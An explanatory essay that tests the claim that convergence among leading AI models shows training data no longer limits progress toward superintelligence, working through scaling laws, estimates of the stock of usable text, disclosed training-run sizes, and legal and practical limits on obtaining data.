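# Does convergence among leading AI models show that training data no longer limits progress toward superintelligence?

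## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, acquire most of their abilities from text that people wrote. Since the late 2010s, developers have improved them mainly by scaling, which means building larger models and using more text and computing power ("compute") for each training run. The supply of human text is finite, so researchers have long asked whether a shortage of data will slow or end this improvement.

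One answer is that training data no longer limits further scaling, so more compute can carry AI toward superintelligence. The evidence offered is that leading models from rival companies often give similar answers, yet their abilities keep rising. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all intellectual work, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher bar, requiring a system to be more capable than large organisations of humans.

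People infer from the convergence of leading models that data no longer limits progress, but the premise and the conclusion are easier to find in print separately than together. James Betker, then at OpenAI, stated the familiar premise when he wrote that almost any sufficiently large model, given the same dataset and enough training time, "converges to the same point" (quoted on Simon Willison's blog, 2024). *A Stargate for Data*, by the blogger willdepue, likewise attributes the "eerily similar" feel of leading models to their having learned from much the same internet, but it concludes that AI development is entering a period in which data is the limit. People who play down data as a limit tend to give reasons other than convergence. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, published the view that today's bottleneck "is not data" but the building of reinforcement learning environments, simulated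 tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards for success. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* relies on an estimate that AI has so far used less than 0.01% of all data, most of the rest being private. OpenMined works on access to private data, so it has an interest in that figure.

### How a model learns from text

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The recipe line "Simmer the lentils for twenty minutes" might be split into eight or nine tokens, with two each for "simmer" and "lentils". In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model receives the opening of the line and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that "minutes" becomes slightly more probable after "twenty". Through trillions of such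 adjustments, the model learns grammar and a great many facts. Post-training follows and uses different material. Developers supply requests with good replies, such as a question about how to cook lentils and a sensible recipe, or they set tasks that a program can score and reward the model for success.

The data distribution is the mix of subjects, styles and tasks in the training data, and how often each occurs. A model trained on a million recipes in English and forty in Wolof will tend to handle the English ones well and the Wolof ones clumsily, regardless of the total number of tokens in the training data. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) formally describes a language model as a probability distribution over strings of text, which training fits to the distribution that generated the data. On this description, models that different companies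 fit to the same text should somewhat resemble each other.

### The scaling law

The gains from scaling are regular enough for researchers to write them as a formula. The best-known version is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, and Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain it term by term:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

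L is the loss, the model's error in predicting text it did not see in training. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain for a model of any size trained on any amount of text, because the preceding words rarely determine the next one. A/N^a is the error due to the model being too small, and it shrinks toward zero as N grows. B/D^b is the error due to having too little data, and it shrinks toward zero as D grows. Researchers estimate E, A, B, a and b from many small training runs, then use the formula to predict the loss of a larger one.

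A rule of thumb for the compute used in a training run is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of arithmetic operations. Each parameter takes about six operations per token, roughly two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A developer with a fixed compute budget must therefore trade model size against the amount of text. If the budget grows and the whole increase goes into N, the data term B/D^b stays the same and the loss cannot fall below E + B/D^b. This is why developers have needed more data as compute has grown. If N and D grow in proportion, using four times the compute requires twice the text. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the last decade, which under the same assumption means the text doubled every year. The best ratio of text to parameters differs somewhat between studies because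 it depends on the fitted exponents.

*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) cites statistics from Common Crawl, an organisation that archives the public web, as evidence that web data grows roughly linearly, while training compute grows exponentially. This mismatch is the basis for the idea of a data wall, the point at which the supply of new, useful human text can no longer grow as fast as scaling requires. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *The data wall is important* objects that there is no literal wall, because developers can train on the same text more than once. The Chinchilla law cannot settle this objection because it applies to training in which every token is new to the model.

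L, the loss, measures how well a model predicts text, which is only loosely related to its skill in law or mathematics. The formula also covers only pretraining, so loss could stop falling for lack of text while post-training continued to improve the model's abilities.

### What makes data a bottleneck

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage most limits further gains. The test is marginal value, which is how much a developer gains by spending a little more on one input while holding the others fixed. Under the scaling law, one additional token lowers the loss by about bB/D^(b+1). This amount shrinks as D grows but never reaches zero, so more data of the same kind always helps a little. The practical question is whether the next dollar helps more when spent on data or on chips. The answer depends on the price of data as well as its scarcity. A developer could copy the open web at little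 cost, but hospital records or specialists' worked solutions may be expensive to obtain even if they are plentiful.

*The importance of diminishing returns*, an economist's essay on Econlib, argues that exposing language models to additional datasets brings "pretty severe" diminishing returns, much as a person who has read and understood ten well-chosen economics books would learn little from an eleventh. (Its author warns that the AI researchers he talks to know far more about the subject than he does.) willdepue thinks the next dataset becomes more valuable as models improve, because one that adds a percentage point of performance is worth a great deal if it takes a system from doing 99% of a job to doing all of it. The two views are less opposed than they look, because the essay describes data that repeats much of what a model has already learned, while willdepue describes data that supplies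 what it still lacks.

Even a severe bottleneck may slow progress without stopping it. Tamay Besiroglu, then at the research institute Epoch AI, spoke to Fortune (2024) of "a serious bottleneck" in data that would leave developers unable to keep scaling up their models "efficiently". Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought, argues in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that the limited stock of high-quality web text made progress in 2025 slower than it would have been with a bigger internet, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning compensated and the overall pace held up. This is a judgement, since nobody can observe how fast progress would have been with a bigger internet, but it is coherent and exposes a gap in the claim. Rising abilities show that a data limit has not already halted progress,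 but they don't rule out one that is slowing it considerably.

Most of the serious disagreement is about speed. Davidson expects data limits to delay the fastest phase of AI progress but not to prevent it. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, which compares his view with those of several sceptics, says the two sides differ "far more about when than how or if".

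### Quantity, quality and coverage

"Not enough data" can mean several things. Forethought's essay distinguishes three of them, a division Davidson credits to Herbie Bradley. Data lacks quantity when more of the same kind is needed, such as more articles like those on Wikipedia. It lacks quality when it demonstrates a skill, but not to a high enough standard; expert-curated, step-by-step solutions to difficult mathematics problems would help with that. It lacks coverage when it doesn't demonstrate the skill at all. Davidson's example is a dataset with many finished Excel financial models but no record of how an analyst builds one.

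Token counts measure only the quantity of training data, and they measure it imperfectly. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that as language models become more capable, documents that express the same meaning in different words have increasingly similar effects in training, so the second document teaches the model little. The number of these near-duplicates also grows faster with the size of a collection than small samples would suggest. The paper concludes that diversity of meaning may matter as much as volume. It models the effect on small language models, so the size of the effect in the largest training runs is uncertain.

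Data shortages also vary by subject. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* lists non-English text, high-quality code, mathematics and medicine among the areas where data is acutely scarce. In *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, the essayist lvwerra traces gaps in models' skills to gaps in their data, arguing that models do well on tasks they have trained on and tend to fail on novel ones. If that is broadly right, what the data covers deserves more attention than the total number of tokens, and a developer with more ordinary web text than it can use may still lack the data a model needs to learn its next skill.

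The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The sample efficiency black hole*, similarly doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data. He thinks developers have instead "dramatically widened and improved the data distribution", and he counts reinforcement learning as one way of doing this. A developer uses compute to generate many attempts at a task, a checking program picks out the successful ones, and the model learns to predict those, much as it learned to predict web text. On this view, the contrast that IEEE Spectrum drew between data and environments is largely a difference in wording, because environments are a means of producing data and a shortage of good ones is a shortage of data quality or coverage. Similarly, the vast private records in OpenMined's estimate are evidence that the world has more data, but little evidence that developers can get it.

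### Five things called convergence

The word "convergence" covers at least five different findings. Suppose that two companies each build a model and then try it on cookery.

| What has converged | What one would find |
|---|---|
| Training inputs | Both models learned from largely the same recipes. |
| Outputs | Asked for something to do with lentils, both suggest the same soup. |
| Errors | Both give a wrong soaking time for the same bean, perhaps the same wrong time. |
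| Internal representations | Both encode lentils as more like chickpeas than like gravel, whatever dishes they suggest. |
| Benchmark scores | Both get 90 out of 100 on the same cookery exam. |

Evidence for one of these five is not evidence for another. Two models that score 90 out of 100 have each missed ten questions, but these may be the same ten or entirely different ones. Models trained on the same text can answer differently after different post-training, and models trained on different text can answer alike if their developers reward the same style of reply. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* explicitly separates two of the five. It studies the probabilities that models assign to text, and it describes as an "even stronger claim" the hypothesis that all models, including those for images, will arrive at the same internal representations.

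*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) shows that whether models appear to have converged can depend on the measure. Eight leading models from different developers scored within 2.9 percentage points of one another when people rated the fidelity of their responses, but automated benchmarks still distinguished them. The paper interprets the narrow range as a sign of a ceiling, which it tentatively attributes to shared training methods. This is close to the opposite of inferring unlimited progress from similarity.

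Convergence also means that models grow more similar over time, which a single comparison cannot show. In the study of random seeds, similarity between models did not rise steadily during training. After a short initial phase, the models converged sharply, and later their similarity both rose and fell. Commercial models that look alike today may likewise be growing more or less similar from one generation to the next. willdepue expects them to diverge as companies collect data that their rivals do not have.

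## What convergence could show in theory

Set out in steps, the inference from similar models to plentiful data runs as follows.

1. Leading models from rival developers have become similar.
2. Models become similar once they have learned nearly everything that further data could teach them.
3. So the leading models have learned nearly everything that further data could teach them.
4. Their abilities are still rising.
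5. So something other than data, chiefly compute, produces the rise, and data no longer limits it.
6. So more compute can carry AI to superintelligence.

Statements 1 and 4 are observations, and we can grant both to test the logic. Step 3 does not follow, because statement 2 makes sufficient data one cause of similarity, and step 3 requires it to be the only cause. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. Two cooks may make the same lentil soup because both have mastered it, but they may also own the same thin cookbook, or one may have watched the other.

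The later steps have gaps too. Abilities may have risen because developers kept adding data, in which case step 5 fails. Step 6 assumes that no other shortage appears on the way to superintelligence, including a shortage of examples of skills nobody has written down.

Similarity among models doesn't prove that they have enough data, but it can still be evidence that they do. It should raise one's confidence only if it is more likely when models have enough data than when they don't. If it is twice as likely, for example, it doubles the odds that they have enough.

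### Three explanations of similar models

Some theory supports the explanation in statement 2. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* points out that if several models perfectly fitted the distribution behind their training data, they would all be the same model. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) similarly reports that some researchers expect models' internal representations to converge as the models grow more powerful. On both accounts, models become more alike because they are getting better.

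They would also become alike if the same data held all of them to the same limit. James Betker's remark about models converging to the same point comes from his post *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (2023), where he reports that image generators with quite different designs produce the same images after enough training on the same dataset. He concludes that the dataset alone determines a model's behaviour. If so, the data determines where models converge, and a developer who wants to get past that point needs different data. Betker's experience of training many models is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, but his remark supports a shared limit at least as well as it supports the view that current data is sufficient. *On AI Scaling*, a forum post, argues that data sets the highest performance a model can reach and that a poor training method can only fall short of it.

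The third explanation is copying. A developer can train a model on the outputs of a rival's model, which is called distillation, and the two will resemble each other whether or not either has had enough data. All three explanations may be partly true, and the shared design of language models may add to the resemblance. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that models' internal encodings were more alike before any training (0.864 on a common measure of similarity) than after it (0.612).

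Similarity is also a poor measure of whether models have had enough data, because models can be similar while knowing very little and can become less similar as they improve. The random-seed study compared models that differed only in their random starting points. They converged early in training, while they were learning little more than how often each word occurs, and diverged later as they began to use context, even though their predictions improved throughout. On rare words, they ended training further apart than they had started. The largest of these models had only 410 million parameters, so the pattern may differ in commercial systems.

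### A worked example

The scaling law can show what an observer would see in a hypothetical case where data is the limit. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated its constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. The example is only illustrative. These values are historical and come from models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens, far below the sizes used here.

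Suppose three developers train models of different sizes on the same 15 trillion tokens, reading each token once. The data term, 410.7/(15 trillion)^0.28, is about 0.084 for all three. Adding it to E gives about 1.774, and no model trained on this amount of text can have a lower loss, however large it is. The models' losses differ only in the parameter term, which is 0.074 for the smallest model, 0.034 for the middle one and 0.015 for the largest.

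| Parameters | Predicted loss | Gain from doubling parameters | Gain from doubling data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 1.848 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| 1 trillion | 1.808 | 0.007 | 0.015 |
| 10 trillion | 1.789 | 0.003 | 0.015 |

When the loss falls by 0.015, the model assigns about 1.5% more probability, on average, to the correct next token. Doubling either the parameters or the data doubles the compute needed, so the two gains can be compared directly, ignoring the price of the text. At 1 trillion parameters, doubling the data lowers the loss about twice as much as doubling the parameters does, and at 10 trillion, more than four times as much. Data is therefore the bottleneck for the two larger models. Yet someone who saw only the losses would see three developers converging and still improving, much as statements 1 and 4 describe.

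If text is unlimited and every developer uses 15 tokens per parameter, the predicted loss is 1.924 at 100 billion parameters, 1.808 at 1 trillion, 1.750 at 10 trillion and 1.720 at 100 trillion. A developer with ten times the parameters and ten times the text of a rival leads by 0.116 when the rival has 100 billion parameters, by 0.058 at 1 trillion and by 0.029 at 10 trillion. The lead halves each time because a tenfold increase cuts both the parameter term and the data term roughly in half. Diminishing returns therefore bring losses closer together even when no developer is short of data.

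Losses approach 1.774 with fixed data and 1.69 with unlimited data, so in principle the two cases can be told apart. In practice, researchers do not know E accurately enough to do so. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated the law from data points recovered from a chart in the original paper and put E at about 1.82, a change larger than the 0.084 gap between the two limits.

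### How far to trust the constants

Besiroglu and colleagues traced the errors in the 2022 estimates to rounding and to a fitting procedure that stopped too early. With their constants, the losses in the fixed-data example become 1.921, 1.881 and 1.863, approaching a floor of 1.849, so the developers' results still converge. But data no longer has an advantage at 1 trillion parameters, because doubling either the data or the parameters lowers the loss by about 0.007.

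*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted the same formula to a newer collection of text, using models of up to 600 million parameters. Its constants reverse the earlier result for a model with 1 trillion parameters, since doubling the parameters now gains about 0.015 and doubling the data about 0.008. With 15 trillion tokens, all three sets of constants imply a model size above which doubling the data helps more than doubling the parameters. That size is about 115 billion parameters with the 2022 constants, 940 billion with the re-estimate and 8.5 trillion with Qin and colleagues' constants. So a shared data limit is compatible with what people observe, but this example can't establish that today's models have reached one.

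The form of the equation is also open to dispute. It adds the parameter term to the data term, which implies that extra data helps a small model as much as a large one. *Skaling* (2026) tests a law in which the two terms interact, and this law's prediction errors are mostly smaller than those of the Chinchilla form.

Abilities have also risen in the past while data was the input most worth increasing. Hoffmann and colleagues list four large models from 2020 to 2022, with 175 to 530 billion parameters, each trained on only 270 to 300 billion tokens. Scores on MMLU, a test with exam-like questions in 57 subjects, still rose from 43.9% for OpenAI's GPT-3 to 60.0% for DeepMind's later and larger Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same amount of compute, and it scored 67.6%. More text had been available all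 along, so the limit came from developers' choices and not from the supply, but the rising scores had not revealed it.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only pretraining, so it leaves out reinforcement learning. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that the classical laws describe pretraining loss under controlled settings, whereas released models have been through many kinds of post-training. Rising abilities in released models may therefore be weak evidence about the returns to pretraining text.

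D counts tokens regardless of their quality. Besiroglu and colleagues cite research in which the optimal number of tokens per parameter was lower for higher-quality data, so the formula should need different constants for 15 trillion carefully chosen tokens than for 15 trillion ordinary ones. E is also specific to a data distribution. A model that reached E would predict that kind of text as well as any model could, but the formula doesn't predict how well it would do tasks that the text never demonstrates. For step 6, this means that even eliminating the data term would not by itself amount to superintelligence.

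The link between loss and ability is also loose. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) finds that pretraining loss correlates surprisingly well with performance on practical tasks, but that the link is "far from absolute". *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that models with the same loss can perform differently across tasks. Two developers' models may thus have quite different strengths even if both reach a loss of 1.80.

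The link between loss and ability is tighter when the training data stays the same. Qin and colleagues found that loss predicted benchmark results in their small models, whether the extra training tokens were repeats or paraphrases of the original text. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on an earlier finding that models pretrained on the same data to the same loss have equal abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. They also cite work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale. A small drop in loss may therefore bring a large gain on one task and none on another.

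### Three tests that separate the explanations

Similar models are expected whether training data is sufficient or scarce, so better evidence has to come from what happens when the data changes.

The most direct test is to train a leading model on text it has never seen, keep its size fixed, and compare the gain with that from spending the same money on a larger model or more reinforcement learning. The new text should produce the smaller gain if leading models already have enough data, and the larger gain if a shared data limit holds them back.

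Qin and colleagues give this test a formal basis. They consider a developer with a fixed stock of fresh text who can use extra compute to train on repeats or paraphrases of it. They call training compute-bound while this extra training still lowers the loss, data-bound once only fresh text would lower it further, and model-bound once only a larger model would. Data no longer limits scaling only if the training of leading models is not data-bound. The fresh text must also be new in content, not just in wording.

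A second test is to compare gains across subjects. Suppose a developer adds thousands of Wolof recipes to the training data and also uses more compute. If a shortage of Wolof text was limiting the model, it should improve much more at Wolof cookery than at comparable subjects that received no new data. If compute alone was responsible, those other subjects should improve too. The comparison is hard to make cleanly because developers tend to add data, reinforcement learning and staff to the same subjects.

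Broad gains are also ambiguous, because adding general text can produce them. Chinchilla, which was trained on more text than Gopher but had fewer parameters, scored higher in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects. The test is most informative when the new data is narrow and the developer changes little else.

The remaining test is whether exclusive data puts a developer ahead. If every leading developer has enough data, a private collection of engineers' design records should give its owner little advantage. If they are all limited by data, the owner should pull ahead in engineering and its model should become less like its rivals' models. The comparison has to measure abilities rather than loss, because the correspondence between the two that Lourie and colleagues rely on requires the same pretraining data. A lasting lead that superior compute or methods cannot explain would be strong evidence that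 data still matters. But a lead could disappear quickly either because the data added little or because rivals copied some of the advantage by training on the leading model's outputs.

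## Estimates of how much usable text exists

If a shortage of text is holding leading models to a shared limit, we should be able to estimate how much text exists and how close developers are to using it all. The best-known estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a paper by researchers at or close to Epoch AI. Its heavily revised 2024 version puts the stock of public, human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This "effective" stock excludes text too poor in quality to train on and counts the rest several times over because developers can train on the same text more than once.

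### From web pages to tokens

Villalobos and colleagues start their estimate with the number of pages in Google's index, which they inferred from search results. They chose 100 words, measured how often each one occurs in a clean sample of web text, and looked up how many results Google reported for it. For example, if "lentil" occurs on one page in 10,000 and Google reports 25 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. Estimates from single words are noisy. The actual median estimate was also 250 billion, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Using Google's ordinary search page could halve the estimate, because it reports about half as many results as the programming interface they used.

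An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes, so a page holds about 1,750 tokens. Multiplying by 250 billion pages gives about 440 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues instead repeatedly drew each input at random from its plausible range and obtained a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

They also made a smaller and a larger estimate. The smaller one is for Common Crawl's archive, which covers only part of the indexed web and holds about 130 trillion tokens by their count. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives a similar figure, more than 100 trillion. The larger estimate is based on the number of internet users. Users uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, and scaling that amount by the number of users in each earlier year and adding up the years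 gives about 3,100 trillion. This total is an upper bound because it includes text that search engines cannot reach.

The next step removes low-quality text. Villalobos and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model performed best when its developers kept only about 10% of the raw web text. Other work supported keeping more, and they settled on a range of 10% to 40%. Keeping 20%, which is near the middle of that range, leaves about 100 trillion tokens.

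The last step adjusts for training on the same text more than once. Earlier experiments suggested that repetition could be as useful as having 3 to 15 times more text. Villalobos and colleagues thought that reaching 15 would require very wasteful training, so they used 3 to 5. Multiplying 100 trillion tokens by about four gives 400 trillion, which is close to the published 300 trillion given the wide ranges. The effective stock therefore contains only about 75 to 100 trillion tokens of distinct text.

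The 2022 version had counted only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, roughly half from the web and half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. According to Villalobos and colleagues, it predicted that developers would have used all of this by 2024, although Fortune reported the predicted date as 2026. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web text trains models better than curated collections do, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Allowing for repeated training on the same text raised it another two to five times. The predicted date moved to 2028 because researchers had revised their view of which text is useful and how often a model can learn from it, while the web itself had grown little.

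### When demand would reach the stock

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways. The simpler projection extends the past growth of training datasets, which was about 2.4-fold a year across about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. The largest of these datasets had reached roughly 10 trillion tokens.

The other projection starts from compute. Under the Chinchilla law, a developer gets the lowest loss for a given training budget by using about 20 tokens (D) per parameter (N), so N = D/20. Since training compute is C = 6ND, this gives D = √(20C/6). A training run of 5 × 10^28 operations would therefore use about 410 trillion tokens, roughly the whole effective stock. Projected growth slows after about 2030 because chip production, electricity and money limit how fast compute can grow. Villalobos and colleagues weighted the two projections equally and estimated that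 a single training run would use the full stock in 2028 (median), with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

These dates assume that developers follow the 20-to-1 rule, which minimises loss but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects billions of requests can save money by training a smaller model on more text, a practice called overtraining. If it uses five times as many tokens per parameter with the same training compute, the model shrinks and the text grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this much overtraining would bring the date forward to 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 requires ten times the text and would have brought it forward to 2025.

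Overtraining is common. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about ten times what the rule recommends. *Common Corpus* (2025), which describes a large collection of openly usable text, notes that Alibaba trained its smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens, 3,000 times what the rule recommends.

### Working out the date by hand

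If the largest dataset held 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and grew 2.4-fold a year, it would reach 24 trillion in 2025, 58 trillion in 2026, 138 trillion in 2027 and 332 trillion in 2028, exceeding a stock of 300 trillion. In general, the number of years until the largest dataset matches the stock is ln(S/D)/ln(g), where S is the stock, D is the current size of the largest dataset and g is the factor by which it grows each year.

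The table gives the years needed to reach 300 trillion tokens from three starting points. A growth factor of 2 is slightly slower than the historical trend, and 3.7 is the more recent rate that Epoch AI reports for language datasets.

| Largest dataset now | Doubles each year | Grows 2.4-fold | Grows 3.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion tokens | 4.9 years | 3.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 33 trillion tokens | 3.2 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |
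| 150 trillion tokens | 1.0 year | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |

The size of the stock has only a modest effect on the date when training datasets would exhaust it. If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, doubling the stock postpones that date by about nine and a half months. A stock of 1,000 trillion tokens would last 2.6 years longer than one of 100 trillion.

*FLUX* (2026) presents a method for filtering web text that extracts 50 billion usable tokens from one Common Crawl snapshot, 25% more than the 40 billion from an established alternative. Even if the same gain applied to the entire web, it would postpone the date when usable text runs out by about three months. The paper is therefore optimistic in asserting that training is "no longer limited by data availability" and that the real obstacle is poor filtering.

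The growth rate matters more. If datasets grew by only 20% a year, doubling the stock would buy almost four years.

Progress would continue for a time after that date, because a developer could keep the dataset at 300 trillion tokens and keep enlarging the model, as in the fixed-data example in the previous section. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could bring gains equal to those from up to 100 times more compute with unlimited text. Achieving these gains would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute, and progress would slow over three to six years before levelling off.

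### Disclosed training runs since the forecast

In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that "we've achieved peak data and there'll be no more". He compared data to a fossil fuel and predicted that pretraining as people knew it would end. His point was that there is only one internet, and the slow growth of the web supports him. But developers had not yet used all the text they could. The largest dataset that Alibaba had disclosed for its Qwen models at the time was 18 trillion tokens, and four months later Qwen3 used twice as many. (The total doesn't reveal how much of the increase was new human text.)

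Other disclosures from 2025 were mostly smaller. Epoch AI lists 30 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 4, 23 trillion for GLM 4.5 from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and about 16 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K2. In 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder; DeepSeek itself gives "more than 32T". The simple projection from 10 trillion implied 24 trillion in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026, so the largest disclosed datasets were above the projection in 2025 and below it in 2026.

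These figures may not represent the largest datasets in use, because leading American companies rarely publish theirs. Epoch AI's database lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download in August 2025, but this figure appears to be inferred from the model's estimated compute. The model uses roughly 5 billion parameters per token, and training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so 4.9 × 10^24 operations would correspond to about 160 trillion tokens. If a figure like this is right and most of it was pretraining text, some developers are much closer to the limit than the published numbers suggest.

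Token counts also depend on how a model divides text. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model designed partly for Korean, reports a total of 12.5 trillion tokens using the model's own method. The same text would come to more than 15 trillion under the systems used for comparison. About 70% of the text came from a public collection released by the chipmaker Nvidia, so any developer's total may include text that its rivals also have.

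DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about 11% of the effective stock, but if they were all distinct, they would amount to between a third and almost half of the distinct text behind that estimate. At the bottom of the 90% interval, the effective stock of 100 trillion tokens corresponds to only about 25 trillion distinct ones, so DeepSeek might already have passed the limit. The central estimate still implies that developers had unused public text in 2026, so their models' improvement that year can't show that progress continues once the text runs out.

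Epoch AI does not seem to have replaced its 2024 estimate. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, reports growth in compute, chips and model capabilities, but gives no figure for the stock of text.

### GPT-5 and the demand assumption

The forecast assumes that developers will keep scaling up pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, cast doubt on this. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times more compute than the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pretraining to continue the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than that of its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, though OpenAI has not published the figures.

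Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training had become a better use of compute. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times more compute on pretraining than on post-training. New techniques for training models to reason then allowed a developer to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would now need only $20 million of pretraining, with the same amount of post-training. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving is a rough figure from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

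Under the 20-to-1 rule, a tenfold cut in pretraining compute reduces the text needed by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. At the historical growth rate, that postpones the date by about 1.3 years. This is a one-time delay, and demand for text rises again if pretraining compute resumes its growth. Epoch AI expected total training compute to return to its earlier trend, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the budget.

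The link between total compute and demand for text has therefore weakened. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Villalobos and colleagues expected the text to run out at 100 times that compute. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, a run that large would arrive around mid-2028, close to their median date. But it would use up the text only if most of the compute went into pretraining.

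Lower demand for text also does not prove that text is plentiful. Developers might turn to post-training because it offers better returns, even when they have text to spare, or because good new text has become hard to find. Epoch AI favours the first explanation for GPT-5, along with pressure to release the model quickly. It also lists a shortage of high-quality pretraining data as one factor that could keep training compute from returning to its trend.

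### Text that developers can and cannot use

The stock estimate covers text on the public web, whether or not its owners let developers use it. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) cites evidence that the number of websites blocking AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI companies, rose sharply in mid-2023. Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* reports that by September 2026, nearly four in ten of the world's top sites blocked AI crawlers that obey sites' rules. Zyte, which sells web-scraping services, counted sites rather than text, so its figure doesn't show what share of useful text is blocked.

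Publishers usually block crawlers with a robots.txt file, which is a request that a crawler can ignore. TechRadar's *‘We believe this is a practical step toward an open web’* reports that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have agreed to support a shared signal in these files for opting out of training. Other companies may not do the same. In Digiday's *The transatlantic push to rein in stealth bots is gathering pace*, the head of the British newspaper group Reach says bots successfully scraped its content more than 100 million times in six months. Publishers in the United States and Britain are lobbying for laws that would force crawlers to identify themselves. Blocking has probably reduced the text available to compliant developers more than it has reduced the text that reaches training sets, and it doesn't remove copies that developers already hold.

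Copyright law also limits how developers can obtain text. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy and language models, describes a framework emerging from cases such as *Bartz v. Anthropic*, under which training on a protected work may be fair use but obtaining the work unlawfully is still infringement. The court in *Bartz* found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sources. Heffernan repeats this figure in *AI Is Taking What You Publish and What You Type*, published on behalf of a company that sells private AI systems. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' piracy claims. However, the court had accepted its practice of buying and scanning printed books, so developers can still obtain the same text lawfully, though it is more expensive.

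Books add little to the quantity of text, and developers want them mainly for their quality. Villalobos and colleagues compared ways of counting tokens on a sample of books that averaged about 140,000 tokens each. Seven million copies of that length would hold about 1 trillion tokens, and fewer after duplicates are removed.

A strict requirement for permission would reduce the supply much further. *The Common Pile v0.1* gathers eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, which is about 2 trillion tokens at four bytes each. Other teams have found more, including digitised historical sources, but 2 trillion is small beside the 75 to 100 trillion distinct tokens in the larger estimate. Developers can also pay for licences, but these may divide the supply instead of enlarging it. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, argue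 that technology companies are keeping data from others through exclusive agreements. They work for Public Knowledge and Creative Commons, which campaign for an open internet.

Private records are the largest untapped source of text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging services each hold on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens. For messages, they multiply 100 billion a day by 4.5 tokens each to get about 165 trillion tokens a year. They seem to have converted words to tokens the wrong way round. An average message of 5.66 words would be about seven tokens, which would bring the total to about 260 trillion a year. Using all this private text would delay the point at which developers run out by only about a year and a half. Developers are also unlikely to use it, because doing so would violate people's privacy, rival companies control different parts of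 it, and much of it is probably of low quality.

Paying people to write is also possible, though hardly on this scale. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

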